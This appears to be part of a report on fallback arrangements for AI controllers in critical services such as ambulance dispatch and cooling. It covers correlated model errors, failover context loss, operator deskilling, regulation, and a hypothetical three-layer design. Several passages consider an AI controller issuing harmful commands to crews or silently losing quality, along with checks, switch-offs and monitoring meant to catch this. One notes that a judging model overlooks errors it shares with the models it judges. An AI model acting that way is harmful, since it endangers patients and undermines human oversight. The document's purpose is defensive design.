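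A check can also cause an outage. During OpenAI's network failure of July 2026, service had begun to recover when the infrastructure supplier's automatic defence against floods of hostile traffic switched on in additional regions. It dropped traffic that OpenAI needed, causing a second wave of errors, and engineers had to get the defence lifted before service fully recovered. Checks also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20 per cent as much as the monitored activity.

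## What should take over from an AI controller?

In most systems a simple rule-based controller should take over first, with people handling the cases its rules don't fit. Another AI model can replace the lost one once engineers have tested it on the same work. A second model can do more than rules can, but is more likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

The table compares five fallbacks by how well they cope with outages, overload, withdrawal, silent loss of quality and harmful commands.

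| Fallback | Events it covers | Time to take over | Capacity | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | Outages, and overload if the operator has reserved capacity | Seconds | Full | Send both copies the same requests and compare |
| Another supplier's model | Outages, overload and withdrawal, and some of the rest | Seconds, after long preparation | Full, up to the supplier's limits | Replay past work through it |
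| A smaller model on site | Outages, overload and withdrawal, and some of the rest | Seconds | Less skilled, and limited by local computers | Replay past work through a version that never changes |
| A rule-based controller | All five, if its sensors work | Under a second | High for routine cases, none for exceptions | Test every rule |
| Human operators | All five, in small numbers | Minutes | Low | Hold drills under a realistic load |

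No fallback helps with silent loss of quality or harmful commands until a person or a separate check notices the problem.

### A second copy or a second supplier

A second copy of the same model in another data centre protects against broken servers and local network faults, much as NATS's secondary computer protected against hardware failures. It does not help if the supplier withdraws the model, and if one copy gives harmful commands, the other probably will too. The second copy is still useful for diagnosis, because if the two give answers of different quality, the servers are probably at fault, as they were at Anthropic in August 2025.

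If the fallback is another supplier's model, the operator no longer depends on one company's servers, updates and legal position. Such a fallback could have kept an operator running through the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. However, it may make much the same mistakes as the model it replaces.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their joint errors, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

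Changing supplier helped little. On the first set of questions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, they would agree on about 74 per cent. An operator who backs up one of the best models with another is therefore choosing a pair whose errors overlap more than usual. Goel and colleagues, using a different measure in the same year, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

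Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The percentages also cover only cases where both models erred, not how often that happens, so an engineer can't use them in the beta-factor formula. They are still enough to reject the assumption that models from different companies fail independently, which Knight and Leveson rejected for human-written programs.

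The overlap also makes models less reliable at checking one another. An alarm that sounded only when two models disagreed would have missed 60 per cent of the joint errors on the first set of questions. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models gave them too much credit because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

### Taking over another model's work

A language model keeps no memory of a task between requests, so the program that calls it has to send the history each time. A failover can lose that history without anyone noticing. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this in *ContinuityBench* with 750 failovers partway through conversations. When their software forwarded the whole conversation, the backup model correctly used a fact from earlier 99.2 per cent of the time. When it forwarded only the latest message, the backup almost never did, because the fact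 was missing. Both versions returned responses that looked normal and successful, and a heartbeat would not have shown that the backup lacked the history.

Pandey and Singh work for a company that provides this kind of software. They tested whether the backup could recall a fact, which is easier than making a good decision. Their second finding may be more useful to an operator. With 100 conversations running at once, the failed requests exceeded the backup supplier's limit, and retrying them at fixed intervals kept the backup blocked. Lengthening the wait after each failure and adding a random delay solved the problem. In a real outage, many other customers would probably move to the same backup supplier at once, so an operator with critical work should reserve capacity there.

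A backup that receives the full history may still behave differently from how it would have alone. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another finish it. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations in each of two tests. In the instruction-following test, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points compared with letting the second model write the whole conversation. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 had a statistically significant effect in one test and 18 in the other, whereas chance alone would produce three or four in each.

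The effect depended on which model came first. GPT-5-nano, a small model, did 13 points better when it continued a conversation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly eight points worse when it continued one that GPT-5-nano had begun. A backup's score on ordinary tests therefore does not show how well it will take over. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying histories through the backup before it is needed. An operator can do this with its own records, without touching the live system.

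Longer tasks show why the history matters. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave models a series of connected jobs, such as buying products that had to work together within a budget, and changed the model partway through. The new model tended to copy the habits of the old one. A large model, Qwen3.5-27B, normally mentioned checking its work more often than a small one, Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it did so almost as rarely as the small model. The researchers also tried replacing the history with a summary of each earlier job. The table gives the average share of the remaining jobs that the new model completed:

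| Change of model | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Large model hands over to small | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| Small model hands over to large | 23.7% | 29.9% |

The first row resembles a failover to a weaker backup, and the second resembles failback. The weaker model did best when given everything the stronger one had written. The returning stronger model did better with a summary, but still worse than if it had handled every job itself. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) also found that the direction of the switch mattered when programming models changed over mid-task. A cheaper model that took over from a stronger one kept a substantial part of the improvement, but it did worse if it received the edited files without the record of how the stronger model had produced them.

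Shopping and programming are very different from running a pump, and a summary could leave out a command that is still in force. The results also suggest an exception to passing on the full history. If the primary controller has been giving harmful commands, the backup might copy the behaviour that led to them, just as FirstEnergy's standby inherited a stalled alarm program. In that case the backup should start from fresh sensor readings and a plain list of the commands still in force.

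### A smaller model on site

Some companies publish their models' *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can run such an *open-weight* model. The supplier cannot switch off or change a copy that an operator already holds, and the model works without an internet connection. It still needs local power, maintenance and enough memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes and one with 27 billion takes up about 54.

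The performance an operator gives up depends on the task. In the reading test that Khraishi and colleagues used, the open-weight DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.774 out of 1 without any change of model, compared with 0.786 for the best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash. An older open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored about 0.72. But DeepSeek-v3.2 is not a small fallback, since it has more than 600 billion weights and needs its own large server.

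Model size matters more on harder tasks. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-4B trailed Qwen3.5-27B by nearly 50 percentage points when each worked alone. Inheriting the larger model's history raised the smaller model's score by about 35 points. An operator with a small model on site should therefore continuously copy the primary controller's records to it, because they will be most useful when the link to the primary is lost.

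A small model also has weaknesses that rules avoid. Nobody can list everything it might do, and it is more likely to share the primary's errors if both belong to the same model family. It is most useful for work that rules handle badly, such as interpreting a caller's description of their location.

### How Google's cooling system returned to rules

Data centres use a lot of electricity to keep their computers cool. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the recommendations cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40 per cent. In August 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly.

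Every five minutes, the AI system received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted the effects of different combinations of actions on energy use, and the system chose the combination that would use the least energy while meeting safety constraints. The system ran in the cloud and sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked the commands again before carrying them out, as ITWeb reported.

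*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a design in which control passes automatically and gradually to the site's ordinary rules if the AI breaks a safety constraint. The system also discards actions when the AI's predictions are too uncertain, and staff can end AI control whenever they choose. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms in the design.

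This is a good model for other systems because the fallback already existed. Conventional automation had cooled the buildings for years, so engineers knew it could carry the full load. Returning to it used more electricity but did not endanger the computers. A company that builds a new plant around an AI controller has no older controller to return to, so it has to pay for a fallback.

Cooling also tolerates brief interruptions, because a large building warms slowly and a system that sends new commands every five minutes can miss one without much harm. The 2018 announcement reports energy savings but not how often the rules were needed or whether they always took over, so the coverage of this arrangement is unknown.

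DeepMind later tried the approach outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, which makes building control systems. The AI saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Savings of that size make a fallback to ordinary rules easy to accept, because an hour without the AI uses only a little more energy.

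Rule-based systems can still fail when their inputs are wrong, as the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system did in 1992. A rule-based fallback should therefore use as few readings as possible, and preferably ones that the AI controller does not use.

### People who are out of practice

Human operators are the obvious last resort because they can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this role is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which are often the hardest. They also expect people to monitor a machine that they installed because it does the job better than people do. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal.

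Whoever takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who has to take over from a failed controller has no such time to prepare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

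Medicine provides some recent evidence on AI and skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a program. According to a review by Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months afterwards.

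The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many received sedation. The researchers adjusted for differences like these, but Zhou thinks some bias probably remains. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against blaming AI alone.

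A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of colonoscopies before using AI and 30.0 per cent after the researchers removed it. Six doctors did worse at the end, five did better and two did about the same.

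The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and could get back into practice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish study is the closer comparison for a fallback, because an AI controller usually fails while people are relying on it, which leaves them no time to practise before taking over. But both groups of doctors still handled the camera themselves in every procedure. Operators who only watch a screen get much less practice, so these studies may understate the problem for control rooms.

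A sudden handover also needs enough people. A rough estimate is:

operators needed = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ share of time they can be busy

Suppose an AI dispatches ambulances to 120 emergency calls an hour and passes one in ten to a human dispatcher. Each call takes a dispatcher five minutes, and long queues form once dispatchers are busy more than 80 per cent of the time. The table also includes an arrangement in which simple rules handle 85 per cent of the calls after the AI fails.

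| Arrangement | Dispatchers at 120 calls an hour | Dispatchers at 360 calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI working, people take 10 per cent | 2 | 4 |
| AI lost, people take every call | 13 | 38 |
| AI lost, rules take 85 per cent and people 15 per cent | 2 | 6 |

If people have to take every call, the service immediately needs 11 more dispatchers on an ordinary night. If they arrive after half an hour, 48 callers will already be waiting, because the two dispatchers on duty can handle at most 24 calls an hour. The full team of 13, working at full capacity, would need another 80 minutes to clear the queue. NATS had a similar shortage in 2023, when its staff entered flight plans by hand. Rules that handle the routine cases reduce the problem far more cheaply than keeping 11 people on call.

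### What regulators and security agencies ask for

The EU's AI Act classes several of the systems discussed here as high-risk, including AI that dispatches emergency services and AI that acts as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not require a backup or specify how much work one should handle.

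Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. Halting ambulance dispatch is not safe, so a developer can meet that requirement properly only by providing something to take over. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

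Security agencies have published more specific advice, which is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations.

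The agencies want any process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They ask operators to set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a standard of performance or safety. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. They should also ask suppliers whether a product can work without a continuous internet connection, and insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

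CISA and its partners are especially wary of language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.

The guidance gives sound advice on what kind of fallback to have, and it favours rules and people over a second model. But it does not set a minimum capacity, a time limit for taking over or a schedule for drills. An operator could follow all of it and still have a fallback as overloaded as London's paper system was in January 2017.

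### An ambulance service with three layers

A hypothetical city has 30 ambulance stations and receives 120 emergency calls an hour. Trained call handlers answer the calls and decide how urgent each case is. A central AI then chooses the crew and moves free ambulances towards places where it predicts calls. If the AI cannot act, each station follows a simple rule for sending the nearest vehicle, and human dispatchers handle the exceptions.

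A separate program checks each of the AI's commands before it reaches a crew and rejects any order to leave a patient. It also finds the nearest free ambulance, and if the AI's choice would arrive more than three minutes later than that one, a dispatcher has to approve it. The AI may have a good reason for its choice, such as keeping a district's last ambulance there, but a long run of these approval requests suggests that something is wrong.

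If the AI gives no acceptable command within 20 seconds, the call goes to the station rules. Nobody has to declare a failure or find its cause first, because the same timeout covers an outage, an overloaded supplier and a model that a government has just withdrawn. During a partial outage, the AI keeps handling the calls it can answer in time. When the station takes over a call, the call's command number goes up, so crews' devices reject any late order from the AI.

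Under the station rule, every station keeps a list of the three stations nearest to each district, both on paper and on a small computer. A call goes to the first station on the district's list. If an ambulance is there, it leaves. If not, the station passes the call to the next one and stays responsible for it until that station confirms, so no call is lost between them. Staff can see whether an ambulance is in the garage, so the rule does not depend on tracking data. However, it may send a more distant ambulance when a closer one is returning from a hospital, and it can't move crews towards a district that has run out of ambulances.

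Dispatchers handle calls that none of the three stations can answer, incidents with many casualties, calls with unclear addresses, and scenes where crews need the police. Any dispatcher may switch the AI off for the whole city without asking, but switching it back on requires a supervisor.

The table shows what each layer can still do after each event.

| Event | Central AI | Station rules | Human dispatchers |
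|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Stops, or answers only some calls | Survive | Survive |
| Overload | Slows down or refuses calls | Survive while ambulances are available | Survive a supplier's overload, but a surge of emergencies could swamp them |
| Withdrawal | Stops, perhaps for weeks | Survive, with slower responses | Survive, but need extra shifts |
| Silent loss of quality | Keeps running, but chooses worse | Survive, once someone switches to them | Survive, if they don't simply accept the AI's suggestions |
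| Harmful commands | Keeps running and does harm | Survive, if the check blocks the command or someone switches the AI off | Survive, if they notice the pattern |

Staff can also detect a silent loss of quality by comparing the AI with the station rule. Suppose the AI normally gets a crew to the patient 40 seconds sooner on average than the rule would, and the difference varies from call to call with a standard deviation of four minutes. Over 400 calls, chance would typically move the average by about 12 seconds. If the whole advantage disappeared, staff could see it within 400 calls, or a little over three hours. An AI that does no better than the rule is not worth its risks, so the rule's performance gives the service the kind of threshold that CISA recommends. The time the rule would have taken is an estimate, and the service should check it against real journeys during drills.

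The drills can run in normal service. Each day, one station works by the rule while the AI directs the other 29, so every station practises about once a month under real demand and stays used to choosing crews. Dispatchers need practice too, and each could handle ordinary calls by hand for part of a shift every week. Drilling one station at a time does not test a citywide failure, in which stations have to pass calls to one another, so the service also needs to switch all 30 stations at once occasionally. It should hold some of these larger drills on busy evenings, with the AI ready to resume control.

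A second supplier's model becomes useful if the AI is withdrawn for a long time. At 120 calls an hour, a 19-day withdrawal would affect about 55,000 calls, with ambulances reaching patients 40 seconds later on average. During the first days, engineers could replay the previous month's calls through the second model and compare its choices with those of the station rules and with what crews did. The model could then go into service with a dispatcher approving each command. Using the station rules in the meantime gives engineers time to test the model, so they don't have to connect an untested one in an emergency.

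When the first AI returns, it should receive the current position of every crew and a short list of open calls. The service can give it a few stations at a time during a quiet night and leave the others on the rule until the first group has run without trouble.

None of the three layers adds ambulances. On a night like London's New Year of 2017, the stations' lists would soon run out, and most calls would reach the dispatchers rather than the 15 per cent used in the staffing estimate. The service also needs a plan for degraded operation, like London's, that every station applies in the same way.
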